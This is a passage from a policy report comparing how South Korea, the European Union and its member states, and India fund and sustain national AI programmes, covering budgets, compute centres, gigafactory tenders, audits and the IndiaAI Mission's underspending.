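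The National Growth Fund is mostly outside the yearly budget. Lee's government launched it in December 2025 to put 150 trillion won into AI, chips and other strategic industries over five years, through loans and share purchases. Half is to come from government-guaranteed bonds sold by a fund at the state-owned Korea Development Bank, and half from banks, pension funds and other investors. Like China's guidance funds, it relies on outside money, but the public half is borrowed. It can therefore keep investing when tax revenue falls, although taxpayers will have to cover the bonds if too many investments fail. Because the bonds have to be repaid, the fund is better suited to financing a data centre with paying customers than basic research.

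### The contest to build a Korean model

In June 2025 the science ministry launched a contest to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that others can adapt. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five teams and planned to drop the weakest at each stage until two remained, giving more computing power to the teams that advanced.

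The first evaluation, in January 2026, eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry ruled that Naver's model was not original enough to count as sovereign AI, after a dispute over a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Motif Technologies, a start-up, then joined the contest but was eliminated in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

Motif's elimination was controversial because its model had the best benchmark result. The model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). The model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

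Motif could still lose because the index counted for only part of the score. Benchmarks were worth 40 points out of 100, expert assessments 35 and user evaluations 25. The index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points, as an official explained in Ahn (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. If the ministry converted the index in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth 4 points in the contest. The best and worst teams in the user evaluation were 5 points apart, enough to cancel that lead.

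The ministry said Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable than the others, according to Lee Gyu-lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Those are fair criteria if the aim is to get Korean companies to use Korean models, but they fit poorly with a target defined by performance. Motif asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores. Some had suspected the company of tuning its model to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

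By September the ministry was reviewing its own design for the national AI model project. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had said the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the Assembly, replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

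In October the ministry decided to finish the contest and start a second, 4.7 trillion won programme for more powerful models. The budget is about 40 times the cost of the chips the three remaining contestants are sharing for six months. The state will buy shares, private investors must contribute a similar amount, and the Korea Development Bank will examine the finances. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said competing with American companies on equal terms was unrealistic and set the goal at roughly the level of China's best models (Ahn 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*).

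The ministry planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and to choose a recipient around February 2027, when the contest should also produce its two finalists. It has promised to support those two through a fourth stage but has not decided what form the support will take. In Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that anyone will use the contest's models if the new programme produces a better one. Bae answers that many companies need a cheap or specialised model more than the most powerful one. Both could be right, but the ministry will have trouble justifying two sets of training data and chips if the finalists end up making general-purpose models too.

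### What the AI Basic Act fixes

The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with votes from both main parties in December 2024, less than two weeks after it had impeached Yoon. The act came into force in January 2026. It requires the science minister to write a national AI plan every three years and gives the national AI committee, which the president chairs, a legal basis.

According to the OECD's summary, the act also sets safety and transparency rules and allows the state to support research, data, regional clusters and small companies. It does not specify how much the state must spend. A future president will have to publish a plan and keep a committee, but could write a plan with little substance and give it little money. The next budget could cancel the chip purchases without changing the act.

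The legal footing may still be useful, because presidents have tended to replace their predecessors' committees. Moon's committee on the "fourth industrial revolution" closed under Yoon, who set up the AI committee by decree in 2024. Lee then moved to reorganise it, but in August 2025 the reorganisation and the detailed rules for the act were still stalled, according to *What South Korea stands to lose from AI project delays* (Yoo, 2025).

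### Gwangju and the National AI Computing Center

Gwangju, a city in the south-west, has the country's oldest large AI cluster. In 2019 Moon's government exempted the project from the usual cost-benefit study. Between 2020 and 2024 the state and the city spent more than 400 billion won on a data centre, test equipment and help for start-ups. The data centre opened in 2023 under Yoon. In August 2025 Lee's government also exempted a second phase, worth about 600 billion won, from the cost-benefit study.

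Yoon's government planned the National AI Computing Center as a joint company, with 51% public and 49% private ownership, and invited bids in early 2025. Nobody applied by the May deadline. The ministry reopened the tender on the same terms for two weeks in June, and again nobody applied.

Companies objected to the terms. They would have had to supply nearly half the capital for a state-controlled business and install Korean AI chips. The public shareholders would also have held a put option, a right to make the private partners buy their shares. If the company had 400 billion won of capital, the partners would have put in 196 billion and could later have had to pay at least another 204 billion to buy out the state. Asia Economy's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* also cites doubts about profits. Some companies seemed to be waiting for the new president, according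 to Asia Economy's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*. But the second tender closed after Lee had taken office, so the terms were probably the bigger obstacle.

In September 2025 the ministry cut the public share to below 30% and dropped both the put option and the duty to use Korean chips, according to Asia Economy's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. The new terms gave the state less control and more of the risk. They drew only one bid, from a group led by Samsung SDS, the electronics company's IT services arm. Breezeinflow's *The state is paying for AI* puts the final public share at 29%, or 116 billion won, and Samsung SDS's at 30%.

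Bidders had to propose a site for the centre outside the Seoul area. The Samsung group chose Solaseado, a development in the rural county of Haenam, over Gwangju, which had campaigned for the centre. Haenam had land, water, grid capacity and renewable energy, and it issued the permits within a month, according to *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발* (Han, 2026).

Construction of the centre began on 3 August 2026. It will cost 2.4 trillion won and should open in 2028 with 15,000 AI chips, rising to 50,000 by 2030. Samsung SDS is to offer some capacity from an existing data centre in 2027. The failed tenders delayed the project by several months, and by mid-2025 Bizhankook already expected the opening to slip to around 2028.

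The local elections of June 2026 had little visible effect on either project. The merger of Gwangju with the surrounding province of South Jeolla had a larger effect. South Jeolla includes Haenam, so the two rivals for the computing centre now share a regional government, a special city under Mayor Min Hyung-bae. Seo (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽*, lists the merged city as a member of the Samsung group. The region has long been a Democratic Party stronghold, which makes it a poor test of whether local AI projects survive a change of party.

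### Party, tax revenue and the president's choice

South Korea's record on the four continuity questions is mixed. Yoon and Lee each replaced Moon's 2019 strategy with their own plans but kept the ambition to be among the world's top three. The science ministry has been in charge throughout. In 2024 the government did not deliver all the research funding it had promised. That funding has since recovered, but most of the large AI sums are in a budget that starts in January. The graduate schools and Gwangju's first data centre are finished, but the model contest and the national computing centre remain unfinished.

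A change of party does not explain the 2024 cut, because Yoon had been in office for more than a year and his previous budget had not cut research. Weak tax revenue made some saving likely, but total government spending still rose by 2.8% in the 2024 budget, and Yoon chose to cut research. His accusation against scientists suggests that he would have wanted some cut even if revenue had been stronger. He began to reverse the cut while revenue was still below forecast, probably because of protests from scientists and his party's heavy defeat in the April 2024 Assembly election.

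Lee's government raised research spending by a fifth for 2026, before the surge in tax revenue from the chip industry, and borrowed heavily to pay for its wider budget. It also kept projects it had inherited. It revived the computing centre and went ahead with buying 13,000 AI chips for 1.46 trillion won, a purchase the OECD traces to an extra budget passed in May 2025, a month before Lee's election.

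For 2027, the president wants to spend more on AI and also has exceptional revenue, so the two influences are impossible to separate. The Future Fund would be at risk if demand for memory chips fell, because tax revenue would drop just as Korean chip makers, and perhaps the new AI companies, were asking for help.

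## European Union: a common plan and national budgets

Three layers of government pay for AI in the European Union, so nobody can change overall spending as a South Korean president can, by cutting the research budget or raising it by a fifth. The Union sets its own budget for seven years at a time. The 27 member states have far larger budgets and write their own AI strategies. Regions, such as Germany's 16 federal states, fund universities and in many countries help to manage the Union's grants for poorer areas.

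Some projects draw on all three. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in 2025 at Jülich in western Germany, cost about €500 million. The Union paid half, the German federal government a quarter and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia a quarter. It was Europe's first exascale machine, the class of computer that Britain had promised Edinburgh in 2023, and it is still among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). (The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC JU, is the body through which the Union and 38 participating states buy supercomputers together.)

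### What the Commission can ask and what it can require

In December 2018 the European Commission agreed a Coordinated Plan on AI with the member states. Each state was to write a national AI strategy. Public and private investment in AI across the Union was to reach a total of €20 billion from 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission promised to raise the Union's own AI funding to €1.5 billion for the first three years, then to €1 billion a year until 2027. They revised the plan in 2021, alongside the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, but left the investment targets unchanged.

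Sources describe even the main target differently. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the Union's spending, describes it as €20 billion in each year of the decade, or €200 billion in total. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as reaching €20 billion a year by 2030, which could make the total much lower.

The Commission controls only about a twentieth of the €20 billion. It can ask national parliaments and companies for the rest but cannot make them pay, because the Union's treaties let it support and coordinate industrial policy but not dictate it. It can, however, require compliance with Union law, for example on AI safety or copyright, and with the conditions attached to Union money. Under the pandemic recovery fund, for instance, each state had to devote at least a fifth of its plan to digital projects.

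The Commission's strongest power is over subsidies. Under the state aid rules, a government needs the Commission's approval or a standing exemption to favour particular companies in a way that distorts competition between member states. If a government pays anyway, the Commission can order the company to return the money with interest. The exemptions cover small sums and common purposes such as research. They generally let a government pay up to 25% of a large company's costs of turning research into a new product, and up to 45% of a small company's, with bonuses for collaboration.

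These limits mainly protect states that cannot afford a subsidy race. When the Commission relaxed the rules after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany accounted for about half of the aid approved in 2022 and France for about a quarter. American states face no such limits when they bid against each other for data centres. China's "negative list" of local subsidies has a similar aim to the EU rules, but it is new.

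### Two reviews of the Coordinated Plan

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the Commission's coordination with member states had only "limited effects". The Commission lacked the tools and information to do more. It had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, and nobody had settled how much each state should contribute to the common targets. The auditors also called the targets vague and outdated.

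The Commission did better with its own money. It generally increased spending on AI research projects, although this did not attract much more private investment. Testing facilities, shared data spaces and an online platform for AI tools were slow to start. The gap between American and European investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. The Coordinated Plan can hardly be blamed for this, since it had been adopted less than two years earlier, but its targets were modest compared with the gap. As the Council of the European Union (2024) noted in its response, the audit examined research support only up to 2022, so it is somewhat dated.

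The OECD's review of the member states, based on a survey and interviews in 2024, found that nearly all had an AI strategy by then, which was the least demanding of the EU's requests. Some states check their strategies against specific indicators, while others rely on general measures of digital progress. Few have commissioned an outside evaluation or report regularly to the public. Fewer than half have a dedicated budget for the strategy. In most states, AI funding is part of wider digital programmes and is not labelled separately, so the total cannot be calculated.

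Governments can count AI spending differently, which makes the €20 billion target nearly impossible to check. Suppose a health ministry spends €100 million on new hospital computers, and €5 million of that pays for software that analyses X-rays. One government might report €100 million as AI spending, another €5 million and a third nothing, because the money came from the health budget. The OECD recommends common indicators for the whole Union. Until states adopt them, a Union-wide total would depend mostly on how each ministry keeps its accounts.

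### From AI factories to gigafactories

In April 2025 the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which emphasizes computing much more than the Coordinated Plan did. It builds on the "AI factories" the Union began in 2024. An AI factory is a public supercomputer with AI chips and staff who help researchers and small companies use it. The 19 AI factories, in 16 countries, are an investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Union and the host countries share the public cost roughly equally. For one call, the Union contributed close to €1 billion and the member states together contributed the same amount, EUbusiness reported.

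The largest AI factories are mainly suited to medium-sized models. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips, and companies are to build and run it. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) divides the cost of the computing equipment as follows.

- The Union pays up to 17%.
- One or more states pay at least as much as the Union.
- The consortium, a group of companies and investors, pays the rest, plus all the running costs.

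The public share does not cover the building or general site utilities. If the equipment costs €3 billion, the Union can contribute up to €510 million. If the host state contributes the same amount, the companies still have to raise almost €2 billion for the equipment, as well as the money for the data centre that houses it.

The regulation allowed the Union to pay its share up front or to promise to buy computing time of equal value. The tender uses the second method, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the European think tank Open Future, so no public money is paid until the machines work. This protects taxpayers if a project fails and lets the companies show their banks a guaranteed customer. However, the companies have to finance the whole construction first.

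The table adds up the Union's planned contributions per site from EuroHPC JU's June presentation. The presentation's figures were preliminary, but the Union totals match those that Open Future found in the final tender. The chip numbers are minimums, given in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union money, first phase | €0.4 billion | €0.6 billion | €1 billion |
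| Union money, expansion | €1.6 billion | €2.4 billion | €4 billion |
| National money, both phases, at least | €2 billion | €3 billion | €5 billion |
| Chips, first phase | 100,000 | 120,000 | 220,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 300,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

The €20 billion expected from private investors brings the total to the €30 billion that officials usually quote. DW (2026) gives the same split between public and private money. Of this announced total, the Union has secured only the €1 billion for the first phase, and it has not yet bought any computing time with it.

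Even the full programme would be modest by world standards. Cottier and Bye's estimates imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has the capacity of more than a million H100s. All seven gigafactories at their minimum size would together have about half that capacity. A single medium gigafactory would roughly match Huawei's data centre at Horinger today. Consortia can propose more chips than the minimum and score higher for doing so.

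### How the sites are chosen

Here, governments commit money to any winning site on their territory and then stay out of the decision, although they would normally expect to pick the sites they help pay for. EuroHPC JU's governing board selects the winners with help from independent experts and a financial institution, which examines the business plan. Bidders earn points for technical quality, benefit to European AI, financial strength, the number of chips and the price per hour. A European-controlled organisation must lead each consortium.

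EuroHPC JU explains the states' absence partly by fairness and partly by "non-imputability". Under EU law, a payment counts as state aid only if the decision to make it can be attributed to a state. A government that chose the winner would probably have to seek the Commission's approval for the subsidy. EuroHPC JU warns that even a promise to fund only projects located entirely in one country could cause a problem, because it would give that country's government some control over who receives the money.

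Regions have no formal role in the process. A national government can ask a region to pay part of the national contribution, but the government must guarantee the whole sum and pay it wherever in the country the winning site is. It could end up funding a site in a region that offered nothing, while a region that had saved for the project got no site.

Portugal is backing a bid at Sines, a port on the Atlantic coast, with up to €200 million for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That equals the Union's planned first payment for a large site. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that another group, which includes Nokia and the telecoms company Telia, wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden into one gigafactory. Each host country has to make its own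 commitment, so any of the four parliaments could delay the project.

Open Future's main objection is that a programme meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies could rely on them for income. The public share of the computing time is too small to keep a gigafactory in business, so the tender lets large foreign cloud companies rent capacity, and the services they sell from it may not be covered by the sovereignty conditions. The tender also requires bidders to plan for a broader European customer base over time. That will be enough only if European demand grows fast enough, and the Union is building gigafactories partly in the hope of creating that demand.

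### Where the seven gigafactories stand

The Commission first planned up to five gigafactories. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission. None of the proposals was a formal application, so they indicated interest rather than committed funding.

The official call was then delayed repeatedly. The Commission had planned it for the last quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Reports ‘Very High Momentum and Interest’ in AI Infrastructure*, and later for early 2026, according to Commersant. It opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites, with a deadline of 12 November. In October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies rarely submit a complex tender three weeks early, so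 the lack of bids is only weak evidence of low interest.

On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline again for the four medium sites, to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, EuroHPC JU, 2026). Under the regulation, states were supposed to make those commitments before the call opened. The deadline for the three large sites stayed at 3 December and has just passed.

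In July, EuroHPC JU promised a selection in early 2027 and a start within 18 months in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. The large sites could still meet that target, but the medium ones have lost almost three months and will probably open later in 2028, if their consortia build as fast as planned.

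### The seven-year budget

The Union's multiannual financial framework sets spending limits for seven years, currently 2021 to 2027. All member governments have to agree to it, and the European Parliament has to consent. The Union adopts its annual budgets within those limits. A new government in Berlin or Rome therefore cannot cancel a Union research programme on its own, the way Labour cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer. But governments can still agree to cut a programme's funding during the seven years. In a revision in February 2024, they took €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe, the main research programme, to help pay for other priorities.

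Renewal is the weak point, because most spending programmes end on the same day and each successor needs a new law. At the last changeover, Horizon Europe started late, well into 2021, and the Union consequently spent €600 million less on AI than planned, according to *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (Science|Business, 2024). This shortfall, which no politician had decided on, was more than half of the €1 billion a year that the Commission had promised for AI.

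The gigafactories are heading for the same gap. Four fifths of the Union's money for them is supposed to come from the 2028 to 2034 budget. The Commission proposed that budget, almost €2 trillion in total, in July 2025, but in September 2026 Open Future still described the gigafactory share as subject to the budget's adoption. If governments do not agree in time, the old spending limits continue temporarily, but programmes whose laws have expired do not continue automatically.

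Companies carry much of this risk. In its June presentation, EuroHPC JU told bidders to quote a price for both phases, although the second depends on a budget that does not yet exist. A cautious bidder might raise its price to cover the uncertainty, or plan a site that makes sense at the smaller size.

### Germany: permanent money for research centres

In 2018 Angela Merkel's government promised €3 billion for AI up to 2025, and it raised this to €5 billion in 2020. Part of the money went to university research centres in Berlin, Munich and Tübingen, and to two centres shared between cities, one by Dresden and Leipzig and the other by Dortmund and Bonn. The centres were first funded by project grants, which end after a few years and make it hard to offer researchers secure jobs.

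Since July 2022 the five centres have had permanent funding of roughly €100 million a year. The federal government pays half and the state where each centre is located pays the rest. The German constitution allows the two levels to jointly fund research of more than regional importance. Merkel's government planned the change, Olaf Scholz's began the payments, and the arrangement has continued under Friedrich Merz.

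Shared funding probably makes the centres harder to cut. A state that withdrew would lose the federal half as well, and a federal minister who withdrew would anger state premiers, including some from the same party. Canada's AI institutes, by contrast, depend on agreements that the federal government has to renew. Parliaments still vote on the German money, so even "permanent" funding could be cut. The centres are a small part of the plan. The federal half of their funding is about €50 million a year, while the plan's €5 billion, spread over 2018 to 2025, would be more than €600 million a year.

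### France: new phases and seven prime ministers

President Macron's €1.5 billion plan of 2018 concentrated on research. In 2019 the government chose four AI institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. A second phase, announced in late 2021, put more emphasis on training and on getting companies to use AI. A third followed in 2025. Most of the newer money comes from France 2030, a €54 billion investment programme that covers many technologies.

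France had seven prime ministers between the 2018 announcement and the end of 2025, four of them in 2024, but the research institutes continued to receive funding. In February 2024 the government cancelled about €900 million of planned spending on universities and research to reduce the deficit. Three months later it still chose nine "AI clusters" to receive €360 million, including the four original institutes. Two likely reasons are that the same president was in office throughout and that France 2030 had set money aside for several years, which left the institutes less exposed to each new budget.

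The national audit court, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the research part of the strategy in 2023 and called for a clearer structure and lasting funding. In a second review in 2025, it credited the strategy with real progress in research and start-ups, but found that the government had done too little to spread AI among smaller companies and in public administration. It also called for stronger coordination between ministries. The weak coordination is consistent with the turnover of prime ministers, since getting ten ministries to work together takes someone senior who stays in office, while a funding agency can keep paying an institute when the prime minister changes.

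### Hungary: €4.65 billion, but how much of it for AI?

Hungary adopted its first AI strategy in 2020, with 71 goals for the decade. In a student study, *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, Ferenczy (2025) checked 22 of the goals against public records and interviewed people involved in the strategy. Ferenczy found financial data for only half of the 22 goals. Documented public investment totalled €4.65 billion, 98% of it in three projects.

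| Goal | Sum | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smart electricity grids | €2.56 billion | Grid renewal, substations and meters |
| Personal data wallet | €1.80 billion | A digital government programme that runs to 2029 |
| Rating health apps | €160 million | Computer systems for the health service |
| The other eight goals | about €125 million | Laboratories, a supercomputer, test sites and others |

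The total is too high even as a measure of public investment. The grid figure includes about €1.4 billion that the energy company E.ON announced for its own network, and counts a European grant of €102 million twice. Without E.ON's investment and the duplicate grant, the total falls by about a third, to €3.2 billion.

Very little of the rest is for AI. The original grant for the data wallet was about €2.5 million, and the €1.80 billion is the budget of the whole programme that later absorbed it. Even the last row includes €29 million for irrigation at a state stud farm. The 98% figure therefore supports the OECD's complaint that AI spending is hard to identify within wider budgets, but it is poor evidence that Hungary built its AI strategy around three projects.

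Some of the sums were also planned spending rather than actual payments. The grid figure includes €415 million from Hungary's share of the pandemic recovery fund, most of which the Union withheld for years over concerns about the rule of law. This was the Commission's strongest use of its power to attach conditions to funding, and it worked against one of the Union's own aims.

Hungary finished some of the work. A 5-petaflop supercomputer started in Debrecen by the end of 2022, some months late, and a government chatbot has handled nearly a million enquiries. Other projects lapsed. The state let the web address of a campaign to teach 100,000 people about AI expire, and a gambling company took it over and kept the logos. The strategy required a review every two years, but the government had published none by February 2025. Ferenczy links the scattered results to ministerial reorganisations.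 The ministry in charge changed its name and duties in 2022, and its minister resigned soon afterwards, then returned in 2025 as government commissioner for AI.

### How well each layer kept its promises

Of the three layers, the Union has been the steadiest in spending its own money but the least reliable in meeting deadlines. It increased its AI research spending and has helped to build a network of supercomputers, usually later than planned. EuroHPC JU lists 12 machines as already deployed, but it does not expect one of them, Alice Recoque in France, to be in place until 2027. The Union's broader promise of €20 billion a year depended on governments and companies that had never agreed to their shares.

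National records differ too much for a single verdict. Germany and France kept their research centres going through changes of government, while Hungary lost track of part of its strategy under the same prime minister. A change of government therefore seems to matter less than whether an institution has its own funding for several years. But Germany and France also have large research budgets and strong universities, so these three cases are not enough to tell whether good design or wealth made the difference.

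The regions are the hardest to judge because both European reviews concentrate on the Union and the member states. The German states have paid their half of the centres' funding, and North Rhine-Westphalia paid its quarter of JUPITER. But these states wanted the projects, are wealthy or have strong universities, and each received a local institution in return.

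## India: the IndiaAI Mission and the states

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (103.72 billion rupees, or about $1.2 billion) over five years. By the end of 2025 the mission had spent 276 crore rupees, less than 3% of the total. The mission has its own line in the national budget, unlike most of the European Union's investment target, so a lack of committed partners does not explain its slow start.

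### Six years from strategy to mission

NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, published India's first national AI strategy in June 2018. It chose five fields where AI might help ordinary people: health care, farming, education, cities and transport. The strategy was a discussion paper without a dedicated budget, and NITI Aayog advises ministries but does not run large programmes. In 2019 it sought about 7,500 crore rupees for research centres and a shared computing platform. The IT ministry had its own plans, and the two bodies argued over who should be in charge.

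Smaller projects went ahead in the meantime. A state research centre in Pune was running an AI supercomputer called AIRAWAT by 2023, and the government promised three AI centres at leading universities in that year's budget. The 2024 mission then adopted shared computing on a much larger scale and settled the argument in the IT ministry's favour. According to Editorji, a new division of the Digital India Corporation, a company under the ministry, runs the mission.

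### Why the money went unspent

India's budget year runs from April to March. The finance ministry sets a budget estimate at the start and a revised estimate late in the year, once it can see how fast ministries are spending. The table gives all three figures in crore rupees, taken from the Government of India's *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2025-2026* and the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026).

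| Year | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 (to 31 December) |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet available | Not yet available |

Even if the ministry spent the full 800 crore in 2025–26 and spends the full 1,000 crore this year, the mission will have used 18% of its money after three of its five years. It would then need to spend almost 4,300 crore a year to use the rest by March 2029.

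Grover (2025) reported that in the first year the IT ministry was still choosing companies to supply the computing. The ministry gave the committee a similar explanation for the second year: it had spent the early period setting up the organisation, consulting and writing guidelines, and work had recently sped up. The finance ministry then cut the 2025–26 budget because little money had been spent in the first half of the year. For 2026–27 the IT ministry asked for 2,000 crore and got half. It can ask for more during the year, but it did not include the mission in the list of priority schemes it gave the committee.

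The committee, whose chair belongs to the governing party, blamed the IT ministry for failing to convince the finance ministry that it needed more money. But the underspending seems to have come first. The ministry had ₹2,000 crore at the start of 2025–26 and could not use it, so a better case for a larger budget would not have helped. The committee's complaint about low spending is more persuasive.

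### How subsidised compute works

Private data-centre companies own most of the chips the government offers. They bid a price per hour for each type of graphics processor (GPU). The lowest bid sets the price, and other companies can join if they match it. Start-ups, universities and public bodies then apply for computing time. They pay part of the price and the government pays the rest.

By October 2026, 14 companies had won bids to supply GPUs, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The average lowest bid over the first three rounds was about 115 rupees an hour, and about 140 rupees for Nvidia's H100. Users pay about 65 rupees on average, which Republic World (2026) puts at nearly a third of the global average. The government therefore covers roughly 43% of the average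 lowest bid, close to the subsidy of up to 40% that officials usually cite.

Suppose a start-up rents 64 chips for 30 days to train a speech model. That is 46,080 chip-hours.

| | Rupees per chip-hour | Total, million rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Average lowest bid | 115 | 5.3 |
| The start-up pays | 65 | 3.0 |
| The government pays | 50 | 2.3 |
| Global average price, roughly | 195 | 9.0 |

If the global comparison is right, the start-up saves 6 million rupees, more of it from the low bids than from the subsidy. But the comparison mixes different chips, and the low bids have become a problem for the companies that made them.

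The mission's original target was 10,000 chips. The total reached 34,333 after a second round of bidding in May 2025 (ETV Bharat, *IndiaAI Mission Expands Compute Power, Foundation Model Development*, 2025) and later passed 38,000. Yet in February 2026 members of the parliamentary committee asked why the promised 10,000 were late. They may have been counting differently, since the 38,000 are chips that companies have agreed to offer, and some may not have been installed and ready. That same month the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks" (Press Information Bureau, 2026). Eight months later the ministry was still working on a bidding round for 10,000 chips.

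Weak demand is a bigger problem than limited supply. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". By August the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, according to a parliamentary answer reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 chips together could supply that in about ten days.

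The 9.3 million hours probably exclude the main users, the companies building large models. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by an Indian policy centre, found that these companies had received over 85% of some 1,100 crore rupees in compute subsidies. At 115 rupees an hour, 9.3 million hours would cost only 107 crore, far less than those companies' share. The analysis describes the 1,100 crore as "disbursed", but that is more than the mission's actual spending and its remaining budget for 2025–26 combined. The government had therefore probably approved much of it without yet paying.

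The government pays only for the hours that people use, so companies earn nothing from the scheme when their chips are idle. In response, the ministry is likely to encourage providers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the new round, it also plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to users as they apply.

Buying computing time in advance moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the taxpayer. If the government bought every hour of 10,000 chips at 115 rupees per chip per hour, it would pay about 1,000 crore rupees a year, as much as the mission's whole budget for 2026–27. If users rented every hour, their fees would reduce the net cost to about 440 crore. The real contracts may cover fewer hours or cheaper chips. Buying in advance will also make the mission's spending record look better, even if nobody uses the machines.

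In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Sahdev argues that the mission should prioritise data over compute. Compute takes over 40% of the mission's planned budget, but its price falls every year without government help and the chips soon become outdated. Good data in India's many languages is scarcer, and foreign companies have less reason than India to collect it. The weak demand for chips supports this argument. However, a company training a model this year can't wait for next year's prices, and developers have already used the subsidy to build some models.

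### Indian models

The government has chosen 20 proposals for domestic AI models. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and speech, and eight are for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. By August 2026, Sarvam AI had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Gnani.AI had released a model that turns speech directly into speech, BharatGen a set of multilingual models, and Avataar AI a video generator.

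Sarvam's larger model meets the mission's target of 100 billion parameters, but size is a poor guide to quality. Telecom Live's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026) reports Vaishnaw as saying that Indian models beat several global ones on key benchmarks. Takshashila Institution notes that the best reasoning models still come from American and Chinese laboratories. Both can be true, because the Indian models are mainly meant to let people use public services in their own languages, and a model can do that well without leading in mathematics or programming. South Korea's contest was more demanding because it compared its models with the world's best.

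The government may also take a 1% to 2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's expected value of $1.5 billion.

Indian developers still need customers for their models. In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to give priority to Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones. That would help Indian developers, but organisations that now use a better foreign model would get lower quality.

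### The other parts of the mission

The mission has seven parts. Two cover compute and models (the latter through its "innovation centre"), and the other five cover data, applications, training, finance for start-ups, and AI safety. These five have had much less money, and the ministry's targets for the second year show how much they still had to do.

| | Whole mission | Target for 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
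| Undergraduates supported | 8,000 | 400 |
| Master's students supported | 5,000 | 500 |
| Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers supported | 500 | 100 |
| AI teaching laboratories | 570 | 120 |
| Start-ups financed | 1,050 | 100 |
| Applied AI projects | 25 | 5 |

The ministry told the committee that it had already met "many" of its targets for the year but did not say which. The clearest results are in applications, where eleven hackathons and competitions had led to 62 prototypes by August 2026 and public bodies were using 20 AI tools. The ministry also wants units in 50 ministries to prepare government data for AI. A separate official proposal for compulsory copyright licences would give developers access to published works.

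### A second phase, promised but not approved

In January 2026 Vaishnaw said the government would more or less close the first phase within five or six months and then start a "much larger-scale" second one, according to Rediff's *India AI Mission 2.0*. In February he said the second phase would concentrate on research, wider use of AI and small businesses. The cabinet does not appear to have approved it yet, and in October the ministry was still buying computing power under the first phase.

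Under the minister's timetable, the first phase would have ended in mid-2026 with more than four fifths of its money unspent. A larger second phase could therefore consist partly of money the cabinet had already promised in 2024.

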